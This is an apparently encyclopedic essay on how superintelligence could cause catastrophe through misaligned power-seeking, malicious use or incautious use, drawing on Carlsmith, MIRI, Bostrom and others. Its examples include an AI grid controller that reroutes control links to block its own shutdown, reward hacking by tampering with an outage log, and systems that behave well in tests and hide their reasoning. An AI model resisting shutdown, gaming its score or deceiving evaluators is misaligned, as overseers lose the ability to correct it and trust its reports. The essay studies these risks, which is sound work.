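# How superintelligence could cause catastrophe: human disempowerment, malicious use and incautious use

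## What superintelligence, disempowerment and the three routes to catastrophe mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans on almost all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. ASI remains hypothetical, but for some sixty years mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that building it could end humanity's control over its own future or cause human extinction. The system might pursue goals nobody intended, people might use it to do harm on purpose, or people who intend no harm might build it or rely on it without enough care. Sceptics doubt that such systems are near, that intelligence brings that much power, or that the danger deserves the attention it draws away from present harms. Some of this disagreement is about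 facts, and some arises because writers use the same words for different things.

### Superintelligence

The statistician I. J. Good gave the most demanding definition. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated 1965 by later writers) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected an "intelligence explosion", in which capability grows rapidly as AI improves AI. He wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it, a claim that opens his paper. He mentioned the need to keep it under control only as a proviso.

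Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, used a slightly less demanding definition: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). He left open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious, because he was interested in its effects. He also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, such as chess programs, which vastly outperform people in one field but are useless outside it.

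Definitions written for the public vary more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published a petition called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) wrote "most cognitive tasks" instead. The release also includes a warning from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio about systems that surpass most individuals across most tasks, which is closer to AGI. In a September 2026 report, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wrote of systems that exceed human abilities "across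 almost all important cognitive tasks", as quoted in NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years*. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* omits both "almost" and "important".

Whether a definition says "most", "essentially all" or "almost all important" cognitive tasks determines which systems count as superintelligent. An AI that beats everybody at 501 out of a thousand cognitive tasks qualifies under "most", even if people remain better at persuasion, strategy and breaking into computers. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, named those abilities as the important ones in a system that might not reliably follow human intentions. So a system that meets the "most" definition could upend the economy and still lose a contest with a competent government. "Essentially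 all" avoids this problem but may identify the danger too late, because a few remaining weaknesses would keep a system below the threshold even after it could outmanoeuvre any institution. Under "almost all important", weaknesses that don't matter no longer disqualify a system, but somebody has to decide which ones matter. An economist and a general would draw up different lists, and the general's is the relevant one for arguments about a seizure of power.

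Definitions also differ on whom the AI must outperform, and by how much. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) requires AI to be "vastly better than humans" at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar, requiring ASI to be more capable than large organisations of humans. That seems the better test here, because humanity defends itself through armies, agencies and firms, and an AI that outthinks every individual might not outthink those. The paper adds that even such an ASI would not be omnipotent and might never cure ageing or reshape matter at will. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also includes the potential to set its own goals. Including this in the definition would partly assume the most disputed of the three routes, which is a reason to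 leave it out.

One proposal turns "almost all" into arithmetic. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sorts tasks into families and compares the AI with teams of human experts in each. The margin in a family is

m = (a − h) / (s / √n)

where a and h are the average quality of the AI's work and the experts' work, s is the standard deviation of the gap from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The AI wins the family if m reaches a set threshold, for instance 2, which corresponds to about 95% confidence. Superintelligence requires a win in every family, together with sustained self-improvement and near-perfect scores for coordination and physical action. The formula has a weakness. The divisor shrinks as n grows, so in a family of 10,000 tasks an average lead of one fiftieth of a standard deviation is enough. That would be a reliable advantage and a trivial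 one, far from what Good or Bostrom had in mind.

Nobody has the authority to settle the definition of superintelligence. The British government told Parliament in January 2026 that the definition, and whether anyone can achieve superintelligence, were still under debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. In September Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would rename AI "super intelligence" in all official documents, according to a law firm's newsletter, Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That usage would extend the term to all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters.

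### Mass death, extinction and disempowerment

A mass-casualty catastrophe kills an enormous number of people but leaves survivors who can rebuild, while extinction leaves nobody. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not people survive. Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would not count if humanity recovered. Disempowerment would normally count, though someone who expected machine rulers to be wise and kind might disagree.

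Evidence for one of these outcomes is often weak evidence for another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why extinction needs its own argument. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some could adapt to almost anything. An argument that AI could cause extinction therefore has to show that a dangerous process starts and spreads, that attempts to stop it fail, that it brings down civilisation, and that every means of survival or recovery also fails. Proof that AI could help someone start a pandemic supports only the first step. The paper also describes irreversible collapse, an outcome between mass death and extinction in which people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation.

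In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, humans are disempowered when authority over decisions that matter passes to AI, human influence wears away, and eventually no realistic way to restore it remains. This can happen without a disaster, and people could survive it and even prosper. Delegation alone is not disempowerment in their account, as long as people can still overrule the system, replace it, or change the institutions around it.

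Those powers might fail even while everyone is alive and parliaments still sit. The central claim of *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) is that theories of government assume, without saying so, that governors and governed are roughly comparable in intelligence, and that the core requirements of governance fail when they are not. A legislature can supervise a central bank because some of its members, or experts it hires, can follow the bank's reasoning and tell when it is bad. If no human could follow an AI's reasoning, legislators could still vote but could not judge what they were voting on. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest ASI might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. We might then live rather well, as fieldmice may in a protected meadow, but have no say in whether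 those conditions last.

"Loss of control", a phrase common in policy reports, is narrower than disempowerment. It means that an AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A single system running on a few stolen servers could fit that description without changing humanity's position much.

### Three routes through one power grid

The three routes to catastrophe differ in who, if anyone, intends the harm. On one route, no human intends it, and the harm comes from a misaligned system, whose behaviour is guided by goals that neither its designers nor its users meant it to have. An aligned system has goals and behaviour that match what those people intend. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a misaligned system need not be conscious or hostile. Malicious use is the use of AI by people who intend the resulting harm or seizure of power. Incautious use is building, deploying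 or relying on AI without the care its risks call for, but with no intent to cause catastrophe.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) counted energy systems among the safety-critical systems that were starting to include AI. Suppose a superintelligent system runs an entire national power grid. It decides which power stations operate, how much current each line carries and which districts lose power when supply runs short.

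In one version of the story, the engineers have trained the system to minimize outages. The ministry orders them to shut it down and install a successor. The system calculated that the changeover would cause outages, so it has already rerouted the control links to keep the order from taking effect. Nobody wanted this, and the operators are trying to stop it.

In another version of the catastrophe, the system obeys perfectly. An interior minister tells it to cut the power to districts where the opposition is organising and make the cuts look like equipment faults. The system does this with great skill, and aligning it better with the minister's wishes would make the harm worse.

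Incautious use could cause a catastrophe even if the AI doesn't rebel and nobody intends harm. In one scenario, the director of a power grid sees an AI system outperform her staff for a year and gives it full control before anyone can check its decisions. The experienced operators retire. Then a winter storm unlike anything in the training data arrives, the system misjudges it, and the blackout spreads from region to region while nobody left on staff knows how to run the grid by hand.

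Each route needs a different remedy. Alignment research addresses the rerouted control links but not the minister's misuse, which requires limits on what any one official may order. The director needed tests and a slower handover. The route does not determine how bad the outcome is, and a winter blackout lasting months could kill a great many people whichever route led to it. Disempowerment would require people to permanently lose control of many institutions in this way, and extinction would require several further steps beyond a grid failure.

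Recklessness makes some real cases harder to classify. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. They knew they were sacrificing safety, but they did not want anyone to die. By the definitions above this is incautious use, though the word sounds too mild. Commenters on a forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, disagree about what to call such cases. One places negligence between accident and misuse. Another, the AI safety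 researcher Rohin Shah, replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

The routes are best understood as kinds of cause, and a single disaster can have several. If the grid's supplier leaves the control interface open to the internet and a saboteur gets in, the saboteur causes the harm deliberately and the supplier's carelessness allows it. This is best labelled malicious use, with incautious use as a contributing cause. A case can also change route partway through, as when the minister gives his order and then finds that the system no longer obeys him. Somebody must also have connected the misaligned system to the control links, so carelessness will usually be a cause in that version too.

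### Accident, misuse and structure

The split comes from an older pair of categories. By 2019 analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse, where people use it unethically, and accidents, where it behaves in ways that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain, and they added a third, structural perspective, which concerns how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent though contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to cause a war that was largely the result of defensive moves.

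The three routes rearrange this scheme. "Accident" is split between a system pursuing its own goals and the simpler failures of incautious use, because a superintelligence that resists correction poses a different problem from one that makes mistakes. "Misuse" narrows to malicious use. Structure has no route of its own, which is a drawback. Asking about intentions focuses attention on an agent, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that changing one agent often leaves the level of risk the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. If the grid's director had refused to hand over control, her board might have replaced her with someone willing to do it. Incautious use therefore has to include cases where competition made caution difficult. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, puts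 such effects in a separate category, systemic risks, alongside malicious use and malfunctions, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

### How near superintelligence is

In late 2026, AI surpasses most experts at some tasks and struggles with others that people find easy. Genewein and colleagues list recent results, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many with machine-checkable proofs, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Turner calls current systems "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but still weak in common sense, and thinks full superintelligence could be a year to eighteen months away. The Turing Institute sees a "realistic possibility" of it within five years. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers believe AGI has already arrived, though that too depends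 on the definition. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI able to build better models without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

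## The case that a superintelligence would take power for its own ends

Long before there were computers, people feared that machines might come to rule their makers. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's large-scale risks, traces the fear back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. It also cites a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that it would be hard to make "the purpose put into the machine" match what people want. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed this worry into an argument about what any capable system with a goal has reason to do. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the argument into six premises and assigns a probability to each. The philosopher Leonard Dung has defended a similar chain of premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), state the starkest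 version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly.

These writers disagree about details and, above all, about probabilities. The core of the argument is common to them:

1. Developers train a very capable AI system, and the training gives it goals that differ from the ones they intended.
2. Almost any such goal gives the system reasons to gain resources and influence, and to stop people from shutting it down or altering it.
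3. A system much more capable than the people who oppose it succeeds.
4. Humanity permanently loses the ability to steer its own future, and may not survive.

MIRI counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The argument doesn't require such a system to hate anyone or feel anything. Stockfish, the leading chess program, is goal-oriented in this sense on a very small scale. It never eases off, and if an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another. MIRI expects any AI that can finish long, complicated projects to behave the same way, because plans keep going wrong and only a system that adapts while keeping its objective will finish.

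### How training could produce the wrong goal

Developers don't write a modern AI system's goals into it line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training technique, the system attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted slightly to make high scores more likely. After enough rounds, it may do the task very well, though nobody has specified how it should. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical arguments, describes two ways this can go wrong.

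A badly chosen score can train a system to do something its designers didn't want. Researchers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it collected along the way, which seemed reasonable. The system learned to steer the boat in circles and collect points indefinitely, without winning. The same could happen with a system that runs the power grid. If engineers score it on the number of outages in the log, it could score well by interfering with the log.

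A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, because training never covers every situation. In an experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, a system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It also learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting the now useless shields. During training, nobody could have told whether the system valued shields only for protection or had come to pursue them for their own sake, because it would have behaved the same way in either case.

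MIRI regards this second kind of failure as the more fundamental. Choosing the right goal is the problem of *outer alignment*, and getting a chosen goal into the system is the problem of *inner alignment*. MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that they couldn't yet give a system even a badly worded goal. Its main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favored one simple thing, the spread of genes, but it produced creatures that pursue sweetness, fat and much else. Those pursuits helped spread genes well enough until people invented junk food. The precedent shows that training on a simple target can produce quite different goals. It is weaker evidence about how often this will happen, because AI developers, unlike natural selection, can examine their systems and retrain the ones that go wrong, though imperfectly.

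A superintelligence would probably be clever enough to know what its designers meant, but the argument requires only that it have no motive to act on that knowledge. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Carlsmith, referring to Russell's discussion of such cases, gives the example of suicide chess, a variant in which players try to lose. A program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win, or to relieve poverty, as it becomes more intelligent. The thesis is only about what is possible, though, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and decent goals could still go together in practice, for instance because of how people train these systems.

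Testing may not catch a bad goal before release, because a system that can model its own situation, and whose goal extends beyond the test, has a reason to behave well until its developers release it. MIRI compares such tests to watching a candidate for high office play a board game, when he knows he is being watched, to judge whether he would abuse power. It adds that penalising suspicious reasoning during training may teach a system to hide that reasoning. Carlsmith takes deception seriously but is less sure that it will be common, because the system would have to care about being deployed, gain enough from deployment to make the pretence worthwhile, and fool people who will be looking for deception.

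### Why almost any goal favours power

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have the same reasons to gain power, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom gave the claim its standard form. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computers to search for proofs. Money would also help a system that aimed to cure malaria or win elections.

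Staying in operation also helps with nearly every goal, because a system can't pursue its goal once it is switched off. Keeping the same goal helps too. If engineers retrain the theorem-prover to write poetry, it will prove fewer theorems, which is a bad outcome by the standard of its current goal. The grid system rerouted its control links for this kind of reason, which doesn't require a fear of death. On this view, repeated correction, the usual way of fixing software, becomes unreliable once a system is capable enough to resist correction and has a goal that correction would frustrate.

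The claim covers a wide variety of goals, but not all of them. A system whose goal was to do nothing, for example, would have little use for money. The claim also concerns only an agent's reasons, which may be weak. An agent can have some reason to seize a country and much stronger reasons to leave it alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who think the danger is serious, accept this point in a reply to critics. Philosophers still dispute how much the claim proves about the systems that people will build.

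If this argument holds, AI differs from other dangerous technologies, because a misaligned system with a reason to keep its power would work against each attempt to contain it. A melted reactor core does great damage, but as Carlsmith points out, nuclear contamination isn't trying to spread or to prevent people from cleaning it up.

### From seeking power to holding it

Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems might obtain power, only the first of which requires superintelligence in the strict sense. The systems might be so much more capable than people that they could invent new weapons, make fortunes on the stock market or run sophisticated disinformation campaigns. They might be only about as capable as people but far more numerous, because software is easy to copy, and could have great collective power if they cooperated. Or people might hand power to the systems because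 they do useful work, as when an army puts AI in charge of its drones.

Proponents usually support the claim that superior ability brings power by comparing humans with other animals. Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the survival of gorillas now depends on human decisions, and this seems to be mainly because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Human dominance may owe as much to accumulated culture and technology as to individual brains. Most importantly, humans will have a great deal of influence over how they build AI, which chimpanzees never had over human evolution.

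He gives more weight to the physical differences between brains and computers. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run at about two billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster. A computer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. These differences make it very likely that minds much better than ours are possible. They don't show how much power such a mind would gain over governments and armies, which is among the most disputed points in the debate.

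The last step of the argument is that people would be in the system's way. They use land, energy and computing power that would serve its goal, and they may try to switch it off. The system might therefore kill them, or leave them alive but unable to interfere. In international politics, states currently have no ruler above them, and Rendall, Dung and colleagues write that a superintelligence that escaped human control might become one.

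Some developers might deploy such a system because they don't believe it is dangerous. Others might believe it is dangerous but deploy it anyway because a competitor would otherwise deploy one first. If the system behaved well in every test, even a cautious developer might see no reason to wait.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each step in the argument for the period up to 2070. His premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well how gaining power would affect those plans. They need not be superintelligent, because they could still be worse than people at many things.

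Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The third column gives the running product of these probabilities, and the last column gives the running product if such systems are certain to be possible and affordable.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Product if the first premise is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 100% |
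| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 32% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 20.8% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
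| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. With the first premise set to 1 it becomes

1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

or about 8%. Even this may be too low an estimate for somebody who expects such systems soon. Carlsmith's later probabilities have to cover every arrival date up to 2070, and an early arrival leaves less time to solve alignment beforehand and more time for a disaster afterwards.

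His reasons matter more than the exact numbers. He leaves a 20% chance that the incentives will be weak, because collections of narrow tools, none of which plans or understands power, could turn out to do most of the work people want done. He gives the third premise 40% because he is unsure how hard alignment is. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But developers need only one that won't do so in the circumstances it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities and monitor its behavior. He thinks it plausible that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training would help a lot.

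Carlsmith gives a 65% probability to a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, because he expects the less responsible developers to take chances and others to follow them. His estimate isn't higher because he also expects "warning shots", smaller failures that alarm people in time. He gives the fifth premise 40% because he sees a very large gap between six hurricanes and the end of human control. A world that had failed to stop the first trillion dollars of damage would be in a bad position to stop the rest, but he does not think it would be bound to fail.

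Carlsmith says little to defend the 95% he gives the final premise. Someone who expected misaligned systems to create a good future could reject it. He doubts that intelligent systems will converge on what is right, and adds that sharing power with AI may one day be the right course, provided people choose it and understand the choice.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Setting the probability that the systems will arrive to 100% would raise the product of the original numbers to only 7.9%. So he must have become more pessimistic about what happens after they arrive, or about scenarios that the premises leave out.

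Carlsmith advises against relying on any single figure. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. A long chain of premises can also bias the result downwards, because people hesitate to assign any premise a probability close to 100%, so each extra premise lowers the product. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith compressed his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but this was only a partial check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also worried that his estimate might be biased upwards, because most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already feared the outcome.

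### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, identify four main ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, humanity might ban the research that would make it so, powerful systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do give them a reason. They compare these possibilities to layered slices of Swiss cheese, because disaster happens only if all four fail.

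Their purpose is partly to shift the burden of proof. A story in which AI destroys humanity sounds speculative, but so does each story in which humanity survives. AI progress would have to stall despite the money and talent going into it, and it would have to do so below human level, because millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and industry might be dangerous enough to destroy humanity. A ban would have to hold everywhere for a very long time, even though each country and company would have an interest in breaking it. The philosophers think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the airship era, but they note that air pollution kills some seven million people a year and nobody has banned its sources.

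Indifference to people would be enough to make a superintelligence's goals benign. A system interested only in obscure mathematics, or one that left for space, would be no threat. But it would also be useless to its makers, who would build another that did what they wanted. Companies also want AI workers that promote their own interests over their rivals', so the philosophers expect the commercially useful systems to have goals that conflict with the interests of at least some people.

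Oversight is more likely to fail the longer it has to work. Suppose that monitoring reduces the chance of destruction in any one year to one in a thousand, and that each year's risk is independent. Over a thousand years, the chance of destruction is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Better tools could lower the annual risk over time, perhaps fast enough to keep the total small. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because they expect dangerous new abilities to appear from time to time before anyone has a defence against them.

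Their calculation multiplies the probabilities of four failures, each on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If each fails with probability 0.5, the chance of destruction is

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

or 6.25%. If each fails with probability 0.9, it is

0.9⁴ = 0.6561

or about 66%. A strong optimist who puts each failure at 0.1 gets one in ten thousand. Moderate differences of opinion about the parts thus lead to enormous differences about the whole. The philosophers think the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable given the difficulties facing each safeguard, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. To stay below that figure, someone who gave a technical barrier or a ban an 80% chance of saving humanity would still need to be at least 75% confident in benign goals or oversight.

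The method does not assume that the failures are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier failures into account. The person supplying the numbers can easily forget to do so, however. Suppose there is an even chance that we live in a forgiving world, where each safeguard fails with probability 0.1, or an unforgiving one, where each fails with probability 0.9. Considered separately, every safeguard fails half the time, which might seem to give 6.25%. But all four fail together with probability

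0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.33

which is about five times as much.

Some of the failures seem to have common causes. Cappelen and colleagues concede that conflict between humans and AI would undermine both benign goals and oversight, and that both rely on fallible people and tools. Fierce competition between developers could be another common cause, since it would make a ban harder to agree and leave less time for safety work. One safeguard's success can also cause another to fail. In one of Cappelen and colleagues' scenarios, a safety system in 2030 stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity.

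Dung objects that the four stories may not be the only ones. For example, many superintelligent systems might exist at once, with the aligned ones holding the others in check. Any overlooked way to survive would make the calculated risk too high, so he treats the result as an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the omissions matter much. Carlsmith's calculation gives a lower bound, because it leaves out catastrophes that don't follow his six premises. The two bounds don't give a range for the true risk, because the calculations measure different things. Carlsmith's covers only misaligned power-seeking, up to 2070. The one based on survival stories covers thousands of years and would also count a terrorist group using AI to destroy humanity.

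### Why some call catastrophe the default

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. This differs from Carlsmith's figure partly because MIRI is estimating the risk from superintelligence built with something like today's methods, while Carlsmith considers less capable systems that might not exist by 2070. The gap is still very wide after allowing for that. Even if Carlsmith's first premise were certain, each of the other five would need a probability of about 98% for the table to yield 90%.

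Much of the disagreement is over whether people will be able to learn from their mistakes. Engineers usually make new technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. MIRI expects this to stop working with superintelligence, because many of the relevant problems don't appear in weaker systems and the first serious failure could kill everyone. Developers would have to get it right on the first critical try. Carlsmith expects a good number of lesser failures first, and expects them to prompt at least some correction. He also relies less than many other writers on a sudden leap in capability, whereas MIRI expects AI to pass quickly through the human range. MIRI's favourite precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. Go is unusually well suited to rapid learning, because it has fixed rules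 and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself.

MIRI and Carlsmith also differ over what training achieves. MIRI believes that present methods change a system's surface behaviour without instilling the intended goals, so good behaviour in tests shows little about how the system would act with real power. This view is hard to refute, because both MIRI and optimists would expect the system to behave well in tests. Carlsmith treats good behaviour under a wide range of tests as evidence, though incomplete, that a system will behave well in use.

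Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring several separate things to go wrong, and he says he generally suspects that very specific visions of the future tend to be mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares think that survival requires everything to go right. In their view, the later steps are hardly separate, because once a system far more capable than humans has the wrong goal, it will almost automatically seek power and succeed, and humans will lose control. Their confidence therefore depends on the system having both the wrong goal and far greater capability.

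### The two premises in dispute: motive and capability

Most of the dispute is therefore about motive and capability. The premise about motive is that training will give some very capable systems goals that lead them to seek power over people. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides this premise into the claims that some systems will have misaligned goals and that some of those systems will seek power as a result. A system can have the wrong goal without threatening anyone, like the boat that went in circles. The premise about capability is that such a system, or a large number of them, could overcome all human efforts to stop it, including those aided by other AI.

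Anyone who rejects either the premise about motive or the premise about capability need not accept the conclusion. Some people may grant that a superintelligence would be able to overthrow every government on earth but believe it would have no inclination to do so. Others may expect AI systems to lie, steal computing power and copy themselves to other machines, but still expect people to contain them, with serious but bearable harm.

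In Carlsmith's table, motive corresponds most closely to the premise about the difficulty of alignment, and capability to the premise that power-seeking grows into full disempowerment. He gave both premises a probability of 40%, the lowest in the table. Raising both to 95% and leaving the other four unchanged increases his overall estimate from 5% to 29%, while lowering both to 5% reduces it to less than 0.1%.

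## The case that people would use superintelligence to do deliberate harm

The argument that machines could take over depends on a system acquiring a dangerous motive of its own. Deliberate misuse doesn't require that, because people supply the motive and the system only has to be capable and obedient.

Some of these people would want destruction, like a cult that hopes to kill as many people as it can. Others would want domination. A president, a company or a faction in an army might use AI to take control of a country or the world, and would usually prefer to keep it intact. Destruction becomes more likely as more people get hold of dangerous systems, because any one of them could cause a catastrophe, while domination is more likely if only a few people have such systems, because nobody else can resist them.

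### Scarce expertise and the vulnerable world

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the cult had limited expertise, and they expect a similar group with AI's help to do far worse. The difficulty of advanced science has protected the public. It takes years to learn, usually among teachers and colleagues who may notice something odd, and few people who want to commit mass murder get that far. An AI that supplied the missing knowledge on request would make such attacks possible for people who could never have completed the training.

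In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would happen if a discovery made mass destruction easy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck, and notes that a technology can't be uninvented.

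Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Confiscating the world's glass would have been no easier than keeping the secret. Sooner or later, nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

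Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, and there is no reliable way to solve global problems. Motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. He chose this threshold because a disaster that bad would justify drastic measures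 to prevent it.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. Superintelligence could make the problem worse by speeding up invention, so that people draw balls from the urn faster. It could also turn a grey ball black, by making it easy for non-experts to do something that experts have been able to do for decades.

Bostrom's remedy is controversial. He writes that a general capacity to handle black balls of this kind would require real-time worldwide surveillance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends him by pointing out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biological technology could kill billions. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA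 to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines.

A simple calculation shows why the number of capable people matters so much. Suppose 10,000 people are able to attempt an attack that would cause mass deaths, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting one in any given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Over ten years it is about 63%. If AI increased the number of capable people to a million, and each was still just as unlikely to try, the world would face about ten attempts a year.

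These numbers are only illustrative, and most attempts might fail. If one in twenty succeeded, the chance of a successful attack in any year would be about 0.5% with 10,000 capable people and about 39% with a million. People who gained the ability through AI might also be more likely to use it than trained scientists, since they wouldn't have spent years in a profession that discourages such attacks.

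### Whether AI gives people these abilities

Researchers have begun to test how much AI helps people in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual filters for dangerous requests, and the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

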